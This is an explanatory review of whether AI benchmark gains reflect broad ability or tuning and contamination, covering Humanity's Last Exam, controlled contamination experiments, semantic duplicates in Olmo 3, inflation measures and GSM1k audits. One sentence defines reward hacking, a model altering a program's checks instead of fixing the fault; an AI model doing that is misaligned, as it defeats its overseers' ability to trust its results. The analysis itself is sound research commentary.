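# Claimed and demonstrated AI capability: benchmark gains and predictions of general intelligence

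## Benchmarks, capability and the meanings of general intelligence

A benchmark in artificial intelligence is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. The tasks may be exam questions, programming jobs or puzzles, and the score is usually the share a model gets right. Benchmarks have shaped the field for decades. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) traces one long slump in AI research partly to a 1987 speech-recognition benchmark from DARPA, the American defence research agency, on which the best AI methods did no better than simple statistics. In 2012 a neural network scored far higher than competing methods on ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark, and the present boom in deep learning began.

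Companies that build large language models now announce most new models with benchmark results, and their executives often add that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level ability across most cognitive tasks, is near or here. Whether the results support such statements depends on how much of the gain comes from broad ability rather than from optimising for the tests. The announcements are a poor guide to this, partly because a reader can seldom use them to compare two companies' models on the same test. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected 231 benchmarks from the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. They found that 63.2% of the benchmarks appeared in the announcements of only one developer, and 38.5% in the announcement of only one model. The count covers press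 releases and company blogs but not technical documentation, where developers may report more.

### How a model gets its score

A language model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. The developer first trains it on an enormous body of text, using an algorithm that changes the weights so that the model predicts the next fragment of text better. All later training is called post-training. In fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts a task, an automatic check or another model grades the attempts, and the algorithm makes well-graded behaviour more likely. A developer can target a particular skill or test mostly during post-training.

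During a test the weights stay fixed. The model works inside a harness, the software that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and retries. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the published method of the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, shows how much test conditions vary. In one exam the model answers 1,000 questions once each, without tools, and a second language model checks each answer against the reference. In a programming test, FrontierCode 2.0, it gets three attempts at each of 132 jobs from real software projects, and an attempt that fails any blocking check scores zero. Scores also depend on the model's effort setting. On the firm's composite index, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which cost about ten times as much. Other testers report a time horizon instead of a percentage. This is the length of task,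 measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate.

However a benchmark is run, it tests only a sample of what a model can do, so part of the uncertainty in a score is statistical. Terminal-Bench-Science consists of 70 scientific research tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. Artificial Analysis reports scores of 63% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 59% for Claude Opus 5.5. If one treats the 70 tasks as a random draw from all tasks of that sort, the standard error of a score p on n tasks is at most √(p(1−p)/n). This is about 5.8 points for Astra, so a 95% interval could extend 11 points either side of its score. Both models face the same tasks, which probably narrows the uncertainty about the difference between them, but Astra's 4-point lead could still disappear on another 70 tasks.

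Adding questions shrinks that error, but it doesn't show whether a model would answer the same question correctly every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts came in families of four close variants. The best five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. When a model got credit for a family only if it answered every repeat of every variant correctly, the same five averaged 85.8%. These prompts aren't typical easy questions, because the researchers kept a seed prompt only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four tries. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant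 progress on the test within six months, so this weakness may not last.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is the benchmark that best shows the pace of recent gains. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, released it in January 2025. They wanted a harder test because leading models had passed 90% on MMLU, an older exam across many subjects (Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and HLE Contributors Consortium, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, 2026). MMLU had become saturated, meaning that the leading models scored so high that it no longer separated them.

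*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, described 3,000 questions. The makers reduced the final set to 2,500 that April after checking for errors and for questions that a web search could answer. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025) documents the change and ranks models separately on the 86% of questions that need no image. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), experts made more than 70,000 submissions, and the makers removed every question that the AI models of the day could answer, which left about 13,000 for human review.

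When Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) launched, the best model, OpenAI's o1, scored 8.3%. Live Science reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 48.4% by 12 February 2026, compared with around 90% for human experts in their own fields. HLE's makers had thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025, which was slightly too early. In September 2026 they released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Artificial Analysis measured Claude Opus 5.5 at 68% on this set in October, and later listings show a newer Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, at 80.2%.

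These figures can't be read as a single trend, because HLE-Diamond is a different set of questions and the original had faulty answers. A review by the research organisation FutureHouse, cited by Baack and colleagues, found that peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. A model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong, so correcting or removing these questions could raise scores with no change in the models.

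The way benchmark makers filter questions also affects scores. *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, by shash42, works through a simple case. Suppose a model gets 70% of a pool of questions right, and the makers keep only the 30% it missed. The model now scores 0%. If its mistakes were pure chance, a new model of the same ability would score 70% on the remaining questions, which would look like a large advance. Real mistakes are far from pure chance, as shash42 concedes, and some of those questions are harder. So filtering can exaggerate the first jump after launch, perhaps by a lot, but it cannot explain a climb that continues over several generations of models.

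Scale AI said from the start that a high score on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended scientific questions, but would not alone suggest AGI or the ability to do research independently. The exam also covers subjects unevenly. Baack and colleagues note that mathematics makes up 41% of HLE, while the humanities and social sciences together make up 9%.

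### Two explanations of a rising score

A benchmark score may rise because models have become better at the kind of thinking the questions require. It may also rise through benchmark tuning, informally "benchmaxxing", in which a developer trains or configures a model to raise a particular score without using the test items. A third possible cause is contamination, which means that the training data contain the test items or equivalent material. The most direct form is test-set leakage, where the data include the items themselves along with their answers or hidden grading rules. A subtler form is the semantic duplicate, a training example that is worded differently from a test item but teaches what a model needs to solve it.

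A model can combine broad ability with tuning. Training it on ten thousand graduate physics problems will teach it both some physics and how physics examiners tend to phrase questions.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is a reason to expect at least some tuning. It holds that once people target a measure, it becomes a worse guide to what it used to measure. Baack and colleagues apply the law to benchmarks and distinguish a milder case, in which developers know how a test works and optimise for it, from a more serious one, in which they train on its contents. shash42 makes the stronger claim that a benchmark measures the simplest way to raise its score, whatever skill its makers had in mind. For example, MMMU Pro is a set of questions about images, but a model can answer at least half of them without the image. Researchers use the term reward hacking for cases where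 a model satisfies the scoring rule without doing the task, for instance by altering the checks on a program instead of fixing the fault.

Goodhart's law implies that a benchmark becomes a worse measure of a skill when people optimize for it, but not how much worse, so the benchmark may still be informative. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, whom Quanta Magazine interviewed, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and has studied why they drove real progress despite their faults. How well a given score reflects the skill has to be measured case by case.

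One way to measure how much of a benchmark gain comes from broader ability, tuning or contamination (test items in the training data) is to change the questions. If ability has broadened, a model should do about as well on held-out items, which were kept out of its training, as on public ones. It should also improve on other tests of the same skill, and eventually in real work. Improvement on tasks that differ from those in training is called transfer. If tuning produced the gain, some of it may survive on new questions in the same format, because the model has learnt the format, but there should be little improvement on different tests of the same skill or in real work. If contamination produced the gain, scores should drop as soon as the questions are new, and controlled experiments can measure by how much.

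Results from real work are the least useful evidence for telling the explanations apart. Output may stay flat because jobs require things that no exam covers or because firms take time to change how they operate, so flat output is weak evidence that models were tuned to the benchmarks.

In a hypothetical example, a new model scores 30 points higher than its predecessor on a popular benchmark, but only 12 points higher on freshly written questions of the same kind and 8 points higher on a different test of the same skill.

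| Comparison | Points | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 30 − 12 | 18 | depends on the particular items |
| 12 − 8 | 4 | depends on the benchmark's style |
| 8 | 8 | transfers to another test |

On this reading, a little over a quarter of the headline gain is ability that carries over. But the subtraction assumes that the three tests are equally hard, meaning that the same improvement in skill would raise each score by the same amount. If the fresh questions are harder, an improvement worth 18 points on the old questions might add only 12 on the new ones. The part of the gain that depends on particular items would then be 12 points, and the 18 in the table would overstate it by half. One check is to run models that predate the benchmark on both sets. If they score about the same on each, the sets are probably about equally hard. The 4 points for style could also be sampling error unless the tests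 are large.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index so that 60% of the weight falls on private test sets or held-out answers. The gap between the best model and the best open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, grew from 3 points to 12. Because the rebuild changed the tests as well as their secrecy, the index cannot show whether the gap grew because developers had tuned open-weight models to public tests. Some results fit that explanation. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the firm counts as open-weight although the weights are not yet out, leads every other model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public test, while no open-weight model exceeds 28% on the private FrontierCode, where the leader has 46%. But the gap is widest on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, and Artificial Analysis lists neither as private.

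### What counts as general intelligence

Even a benchmark gain that transferred perfectly would not settle whether a model is generally intelligent, because people mean different things by the phrase. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser describes how the term spread from a small community of researchers in the 1990s into corporate use, and how two separate ideas merged in the process: generality, or the range of things a system can do, and how well it does them. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow range of tasks, whereas the earliest large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford declared in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, because they put most weight on range.

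Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave the most mathematical definition in 2007. Intelligence, for them, is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they wrote it as a sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum runs over all computable environments with suitably bounded rewards, and simple environments count more than complicated ones. No general procedure can compute K, so testers can only approximate the sum. The formula also doesn't define a human-level score, so anyone who wants to use it to announce AGI has to choose the threshold.

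François Chollet argued in 2019 that skill alone is the wrong thing to measure, because a developer can produce skill at almost any task with enough training data. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, given what a system already knew and how much experience it needed. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers whom Musser interviewed, similarly criticizes current models on the grounds that a truly intelligent system should not have to train on the entire internet.

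In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed assessing general intelligence as a profile of ten equally weighted areas of ability, with a well-educated adult as the standard. The areas are drawn from the abilities psychologists distinguish in human cognition, including knowledge, reasoning, visual processing and the storage of long-term memories. A system that stores no new memories loses most of the credit for that area, however well it performs in the others.

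Economic definitions of artificial general intelligence are based on the work a system can do. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the management scholar Ethan Mollick defines it more loosely as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. He points out that this leaves out most actual jobs, because computer tasks are only part of them.

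An assistant that did most computer tasks at expert level, had learned to do so from trillions of words, and retained nothing from one day to the next would meet Mollick's definition of general intelligence. It would fall short of the Hendrycks profile because of its memory, and do badly by Chollet's standard because its skill came from so much training. Whether it met the definition in OpenAI's charter would depend on how much of the economy's value comes from desk work and how much supervision the assistant needed. Legg and Hutter's measure would probably rank it far above a chess program, but that measure sets no threshold for general intelligence. A program that mastered any new puzzle within a few tries but contained no knowledge of law, medicine or accounting would do well by Chollet's standard and fail the economic definitions.

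Benchmarks share this vagueness. Baack and colleagues found that the makers of two popular ones, MMMU and MMLU-Pro, aimed to track progress towards "Expert AGI". Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues had defined that level as matching the 90th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The definition does not specify which adults count as skilled, or how many tasks are enough. The dispute over whether any model has reached AGI is therefore partly about evidence and partly about how to define the term.

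There are three main views of the gains. Some observers think they are mostly broad, so a model that does better on exams is also more capable at nearly everything else. Sceptics think they come mostly from tuning models to the benchmarks, and expect them to shrink whenever someone writes new questions. Others, including Mollick, think they are real but uneven, with expert performance in some tasks and surprising weakness in others. This last view is the hardest to refute, because almost any mixture of results fits it unless its supporters say beforehand where the weak spots are.

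## Controlled experiments: what training near a test does to its score

When a commercial model does worse on fresh questions than on public ones, outsiders can only guess at what was in its training data. Researchers can control the data by doing the training themselves. They train two copies of a model on data that differ in one respect, such as the presence of test questions, and attribute the difference in scores to that. Training is expensive, so most of these experiments use models much smaller than commercial ones.

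### What leaked answers are worth

Test-set leakage is the easiest case to simulate. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares three fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion weights. The first copy was trained on 15,000 clean examples and averaged 42.5% on six maths and science benchmarks. The second was trained on about 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of all six benchmarks, and averaged 53.3%. The leak therefore raised the average by 10.8 points, although both copies scored 77.5% on AMC23, a set of competition problems. The third copy was trained on 1.2 million clean examples and averaged 61.2%. Three repetitions of the leaked questions therefore helped less than a very large supply of clean examples, assuming those examples really were clean.

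In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), researchers trained models from scratch on text containing varying numbers of copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems. Scores rose with the number of copies and with the size of the model. But the largest model had only 344 million weights, which is tiny by current standards.

*Gaperon* (2025) reports on a family of French and English models. The developers deliberately continued training an 8-billion-weight model on a data mix in which up to 75% came from benchmark test sets. Its scores rose less than they had expected. The contaminated model matched state-of-the-art models without going far beyond them, and at higher proportions of test data it memorised the benchmarks.

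### Training on the test task

A developer can also prepare a model for a type of test without using any of its questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. Some developers add question-and-answer material to the text used for initial training. Others choose their mixture of text by training trial models and checking which does best on benchmarks. The three researchers regard these practices as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and focus on how to compare models that have had different amounts of such training.

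They took 56 base models, which have had only the initial training on text, with between 70 million and 70 billion weights. The tests were MMLU and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems that take several steps to solve. They divided the models at November 2023, because developers' technical reports began to mention such practices from about then. To compare like with like, they estimated each model's training compute, meaning the number of arithmetic operations in its initial training, and fitted this equation:

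A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

A is the model's accuracy and C is its compute. Below the compute threshold c, a model can only guess and scores r. Above that threshold, α is the rate at which accuracy rises with compute. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, and ε is noise. θ is the average accuracy lead of newer models over older ones with the same compute. It was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

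The researchers corrected for this by giving every model the same preparation before testing it. For MMLU, they fine-tuned all 56 models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks. For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 mathematics problems. Afterwards, θ was 0.5 points on each test, too small to distinguish from zero. The older models had improved a great deal, some of them from chance level, while the newer ones improved comparatively little, as expected if they had already had similar training.

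Models with more compute still scored higher after the correction, and compute predicted accuracy even more closely than before, so the heavy fine-tuning had not hidden real differences by pushing every model up to the same ceiling. The researchers also tested the method on a lead they had created themselves by fine-tuning copies of the older models. These copies outscored the untouched originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the gap between the two generations. When both groups then received the full preparation, the lead shrank to 0.6 points on each test.

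A further experiment makes it unlikely that leaked questions produced the newer models' advantage. ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, normally use a "cloze" format, in which the model never sees a list of options. The tester measures the probability the model assigns to each possible answer as a continuation of the question, and takes the most probable as the model's choice. Newer models had no significant lead in this format. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, with lettered options, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC-Challenge and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Changing MMLU from multiple choice to cloze reduced their lead from 6.8 points to 0.8. Newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions, but didn't necessarily know more.

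The same result bears on "emergent" abilities, which seem to be absent from small models and to appear rather suddenly above a certain size. On MMLU, the older models did no better than chance until their training compute reached about 1.3 × 10²² operations. After fine-tuning on 64,000 practice questions, the threshold fell to 5.6 × 10²⁰, less than a twentieth as much. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of compute also fit much better, explaining 95% of the variation instead of 63%. Small models apparently had some of the relevant knowledge all along but could not handle the format. The sharp rise on MMLU remained when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried a graded score, although other researchers had suggested that emergence comes from scoring answers as simply right or wrong.

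Adjusting for test-task training also shrinks the field's apparent progress. The researchers drew one curve through the best accuracy at each level of compute for the older models and another for all the models, then measured the area between them. The adjustment reduced that area from 0.18 to 0.03 on MMLU and from 0.42 to 0.08 on GSM8K. Before the adjustment, Qwen 1.5, whose developers had included instruction data in its initial training, looked clearly better than Llama 2, and the Pythia models seemed to perform no better than chance. Afterwards, the three families followed much the same trend.

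Leakage of the exact test questions may distort rankings less. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title partly on 74 versions of Llama 2, each fine-tuned on one benchmark under a known condition. Its method compares performance on each original question with performance on a paraphrase that requires the same skill. The two conclusions are compatible because a ranking changes only if some models have had much more help than others, and Pythia and Qwen 1.5 probably had very different amounts.

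These results leave room for some real progress. θ compares models with equal compute, so it leaves out whatever newer models gained from having more. Efficiency also improved. Llama 3 8B closely matched Llama 2 70B, which used similar training compute but costs far more to run. And training on 600,000 mathematics problems presumably teaches a model some mathematics. But the correction shows that a modest amount of extra training could give the newer models' lead to any model with the same compute. Whether that lead counts as a real improvement depends on whether the task itself matters or only stands in for something broader, as multiple-choice questions almost always do.

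The models also predate the heavy use of reinforcement learning in current systems. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that their findings held for 36 more models with instruction or chat training and on five harder benchmarks, but those tests also came before that shift.

### Duplicates that filters miss

Semantic duplicates are reworded equivalents of test items, so training on them falls between training on leaked questions and general practice. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call this soft contamination in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They looked for it in the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish their data.

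The researchers searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a random 1% of its initial training text, about 260 gigabytes altogether. They converted each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for passages with similar meanings. For each test item, they then took up to 100 passages from the most similar 0.1% in each of five datasets. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged whether each passage was a true duplicate, and a stronger model rechecked the ones it flagged.

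One match, for example, involved an exercise from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems. The task is to write a function that flattens a nested list, turning a list of lists into a single list. The training data contained a function that did this with different variable names and a different method. A model that has learned the training function can solve the exercise, even though the two texts share little wording.

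Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate in the data, and so did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. The researchers found no duplicates of MuSR, which tests reasoning about short stories such as murder mysteries. But they found that the reinforcement-learning data contained verbatim copies of at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles. The Olmo team has since fixed this error.

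The MBPP figure is less damning than it may seem, because any large body of Python code will include a function that flattens a list, and human programmers learn such routines from textbooks. A model that passes MBPP can reproduce standard routines, which is useful, but its score is little evidence that it can solve problems nobody has written up. Contest problems usually demand more invention, so the CodeForces figure matters more, but it is also more sensitive to errors by the judge. If a judge examines 100 candidates per problem and wrongly accepts 1% of the non-duplicates, about 63% of problems with no real duplicate will still appear to have one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, if the errors are independent). When the researchers checked the first judge against 190 pairs they had labelled by hand, it accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates. The stronger model's second check will have removed some of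 these errors, and the first judge also missed many true matches, so the researchers treat their figures as lower bounds. That seems safe for MBPP, where about 40% of the candidates were duplicates, but for CodeForces it depends heavily on how accurate the second check was.

Developers try to remove test material before training, mostly by looking for shared strings of text. The filter for GPT-3 looked for runs of 13 words that also occurred in a test item. Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced several published filters and applied them to the duplicates they had found. The best single method, a search for matching 50-character strings that OpenAI used for GPT-4, removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP ones. All the methods together removed 10.9% and 0.6%. These percentages probably understate how well the filters work on raw data, because the Olmo team had already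 run a string filter over this corpus, which should have removed the easiest cases. Even so, string matching can't find a problem that has been restated in new words.

Nvidia's report *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a better filter, which combines embeddings with a language-model judge, much like the search of Olmo 3. It removed 20,671 examples, about 0.09% of the post-training data. These examples matched 6.0% of the questions in 30 benchmarks. That figure is far below 76% or 100%, but the data, the benchmarks and the judge's rules were all different, so the comparison is weak evidence of which corpus was cleaner. The report also gives a selfish reason to filter, which is that contaminated benchmark scores can lead developers to keep a worse version of a model.

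### Training on half a benchmark

Finding duplicates doesn't show that they raise scores. To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues randomly split three benchmarks in half. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight version of Olmo 3 on exact copies or semantic duplicates of the items in one half, then tested it on both halves. They created the semantic duplicates for the experiment, for example by generating a new mystery with the same logical structure. They also tested the model on a related benchmark to see whether any gain carried over. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

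| Test and training examples | Seen half | Unseen half | Related test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, before fine-tuning | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR, exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR, semantic duplicates | 85.7 to 87.5 | 86.0 to 87.9 | 28.3 to 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic, before fine-tuning | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates | 28.0 to 39.2 | 28.4 to 36.8 | 49.3 to 50.7 |
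| MBPP, before fine-tuning | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. Training on a duplicate of a mystery helped the model no more with that mystery than with the others, so the model had learned how to solve this kind of problem. This looks very much like training on the test task. Held-out questions therefore give less protection than one might hope. If a developer trains on close imitations of a benchmark's public half, scores on the secret half can rise just as much.

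The other two benchmarks fit this pattern less closely. On ZebraLogic, training on exact copies added 11.5 points on the seen half and 6.5 on the unseen half. Semantic duplicates barely helped, and the most heavily altered ones lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. About half of ZebraLogic had already leaked into Olmo 3's training data, so many of the "unseen" puzzles were not new to the model. On MBPP, exact copies helped mainly with the exercises they copied, while semantic duplicates added about 7 points on the unseen half.

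Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain shallow when it reaches the unseen items of the same benchmark but not related benchmarks. Their evidence that gains don't reach related benchmarks is weak, as they acknowledge. The related test for MuSR was TrueDetective, on which the model scored 28% when guessing would earn about 24%, and a test that hard can't register a modest improvement. For ZebraLogic they used ARC-Challenge, though there is little reason to expect logic puzzles to help with science questions. Only the control for MBPP, another programming benchmark called HumanEval, could easily have shown transfer, and it did. The HumanEval score rose by 11.7 points after training on semantic duplicates, though standard errors of nearly 4 points on each score make the size of that rise very uncertain.

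The worked solutions in the training examples came from Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model than Olmo 3. Part of the 20-point gain on MuSR may therefore come from imitating good reasoning, and the researchers found that gains were larger when a better model wrote the solutions. When they fine-tuned the model on the passages in Olmo 3's data that were most similar to MuSR items without being duplicates, its accuracy hardly changed. But none of those passages resembled a MuSR problem very closely, so this comparison can't separate the effect of duplicates from the effect of training on any murder mysteries with good worked solutions.

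### A more realistic dose

In those runs the model trained on little besides duplicates, so Spiesberger and colleagues tried a smaller share of them, based on what they had found in Olmo 3's data. There, about 40% of the closest 0.1% of matches to an MBPP item were true duplicates, or roughly 4 duplicates of each item per 10,000 training examples. The researchers fine-tuned three base models on 10,000 ordinary examples, then repeated the runs with 500 of those examples replaced by semantic duplicates of MuSR items, four for each of the 125 items in one half.

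After ten passes through the data, the contaminated version of Olmo 3 led the clean one by 11.4 points on unseen items. The lead was 9.9 points for Qwen3-8B and 11.4 for Qwen3.5-9B. The Olmo 3 result is the least certain. Its two versions were level on unseen items after five passes, and the later gap arose partly because the clean version fell from 57.4% to 51.0%. The contaminated version's final score was only about 5 points above the clean version's score at five passes. The Qwen models showed a clear difference by the fifth pass, and their clean versions improved on their starting scores.

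The number of duplicates is realistic for a single item but perhaps not for the benchmark as a whole. Four duplicates for each of 125 items meant that 5% of all the training examples imitated MuSR, whereas the real Olmo 3 data contained no such examples. The rate of four per item came from elementary Python exercises, which are very common. So the experiment is probably less representative of MuSR than of a benchmark whose contents are common in ordinary training data, or one that a developer has chosen to imitate. However, developers increasingly generate rephrased training examples by machine, and the researchers expect duplicates to be more common in the closed data of leading companies than in Olmo 3's.

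Spiesberger and colleagues say that benchmark gains are real but confounded, and so partly shallow. They worry that readers will take the paper as a debunking of language models. They also take seriously the objection that shallow learning may be good enough: if a developer trains a model on nearly every task people bring to it, customers may not care how it would do on an unfamiliar one. This seems right for routine work, but it is a poor defence of a claim to general intelligence, at least on definitions like Chollet's, which are based on how efficiently a system learns something new.

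### Measuring inflation

To say how much of a gain is shallow, one needs a measure that ignores real improvement. Thankaraj, Abbas and colleagues, in *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence*, propose one that they call the Inflation Score. It is the change in the gap between benchmark accuracy and held-out accuracy when a developer adds some body of training data, compared with a baseline model that did not get the data. In symbols:

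I = (B₁ − H₁) − (B₀ − H₀)

B is accuracy on the benchmark and H is accuracy on a held-out set that requires the same ability. The subscript 1 marks the model with the added data and 0 marks the baseline. Suppose the baseline scores 50% on the benchmark and 48% on the held-out set, and the added data raise these to 70% and 55%. The benchmark score rises by 20 points and the held-out score by only 7, so the gap between them grows from 2 points to 15 and the Inflation Score is 13. If both scores had risen by 20 points, the Inflation Score would have been zero. Because the baseline gap is subtracted, the two sets needn't be equally hard, but a given improvement in ability still has to move both scores by about the same amount.

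The answer depends heavily on which held-out set one uses. The results of Spiesberger and colleagues allow a rough calculation, if one assumes that both halves of each benchmark started at the same score:

| Training examples | Inflation against the unseen half | Inflation against the related test |
|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 0.6 | 22.5 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 5.0 | 12.1 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 14.2 | 22.7 |
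| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 1.5 | −3.0 |

MuSR shows almost no inflation when compared with its own unseen half. Its whole gain looks inflated when compared with TrueDetective, but that result was inevitable because TrueDetective was too hard for the model to improve on. A fair held-out set has to differ from the benchmark in style, require the same skill, and be easy enough for the model to improve on. The figure for MBPP is negative because scores rose more on the related test than on the benchmark.

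Thankaraj and colleagues used their score to compare training on test questions with training on synthetic data (examples written by a model). They found that training on synthetic data that resembled a benchmark but contained none of its questions could inflate the score as much as training on the test set. This agrees with the MuSR result, in which training on imitations raised the score as much as training on exact copies.

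They also built Factory-GSM, a rewrite of GSM8K that changes the setting of each word problem but keeps the solution steps. Models tuned on benchmark-like data did substantially worse on it. A model that had learned to reason through such problems should score about the same on both versions, so the drop suggests that the tuning had taught shortcuts tied to GSM8K's style. The correction by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues can't detect such shortcuts, because it makes models comparable on GSM8K without testing whether their skill carries over to problems with new settings.

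Such data are harder to filter out than copies of test questions, because no single example has to match a question. Thankaraj and colleagues detected the tuning better, though imperfectly, by comparing gradients than by comparing embeddings. A gradient describes how a training example would change a model's weights. If many examples push the weights in the same direction as the benchmark's questions do, the data are probably specialised for that benchmark.

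### The unknown dose in commercial models

These experiments measure how far a score moves when researchers add a known amount of training near a test, but they don't show how much of that training a closed commercial model has had. Spiesberger and colleagues could search Olmo 3 only because its developers publish their data, and they say it would be unfair to conclude that Olmo 3 is unusually contaminated. Companies that keep their data private may have more duplicates, because their corpora are larger, or fewer if they filter as Nvidia does. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' correction doesn't require access to the training data, but it requires fine-tuning every model in the comparison in the same way, which outsiders generally can't do with a closed model.

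Attempts to infer contamination from a model's behaviour are not yet dependable. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026), detection methods gave the right answer in only 201 of 335 test cases. A simple alternative is to paraphrase the questions and see whether the score drops. *CleanScore* (2026) reports testing this on models that researchers had deliberately contaminated. Paraphrasing exposed only about 6 points of inflation, the part that depended on the original wording, so a model can pass such an audit even when much of its score comes from contamination. Positive findings are more informative. For example, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some public base models write out complete test questions and answers that were nowhere in their prompts.

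## Audits of released models: leaked questions and altered tasks

Outsiders can test a released model without access to its training data. They can write a new version of a benchmark, alter a task that may have been in that data, or check whether the model reproduces test questions that were not in its prompt. A lower score on a new or altered test may mean that the model had learned the original, or only that the new version is harder.

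### A matched replica of GSM8K

By 2024, the grade-school word problems in GSM8K had been public for about three years, and Hugh Zhang, Jeff Da and colleagues at Scale AI suspected that some models had partly memorised them. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), they paid people to write GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 new problems in the same style, without help from language models. They matched it to GSM8K on how often people solved the problems, how many steps the solutions took and how large the answers were, and kept it private so that developers could not train on it.

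Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Several families of models did worse on GSM1k at almost every size, which is less likely to be chance than a single low score. The leading models of the time, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. If a model gets 80% on both sets, the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points, so a gap of 1 or 2 points could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues also found that models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to have larger gaps, as expected if memorisation caused them. The relationship was fairly weak, and even models with large gaps solved many of the new problems.

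People found the two sets about equally hard, so a large gap between a model's scores on them is decent evidence of contamination. A small gap is harder to interpret, because the kind of training that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied would raise both scores by about the same amount. GSM1k therefore suggests that the leading models of 2024 had not memorised much of GSM8K, but it can't show how heavily their developers had trained them on that type of problem.

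### Rewording and noise

Rewording old questions with a language model takes far less work than having people write new ones. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) had GPT-4o write two variants of each of 100 MMLU questions. One was a paraphrase, and the other replaced the names of key people or things with descriptions of them. Six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, averaged 61.5% accuracy on the original questions, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the versions with descriptions.

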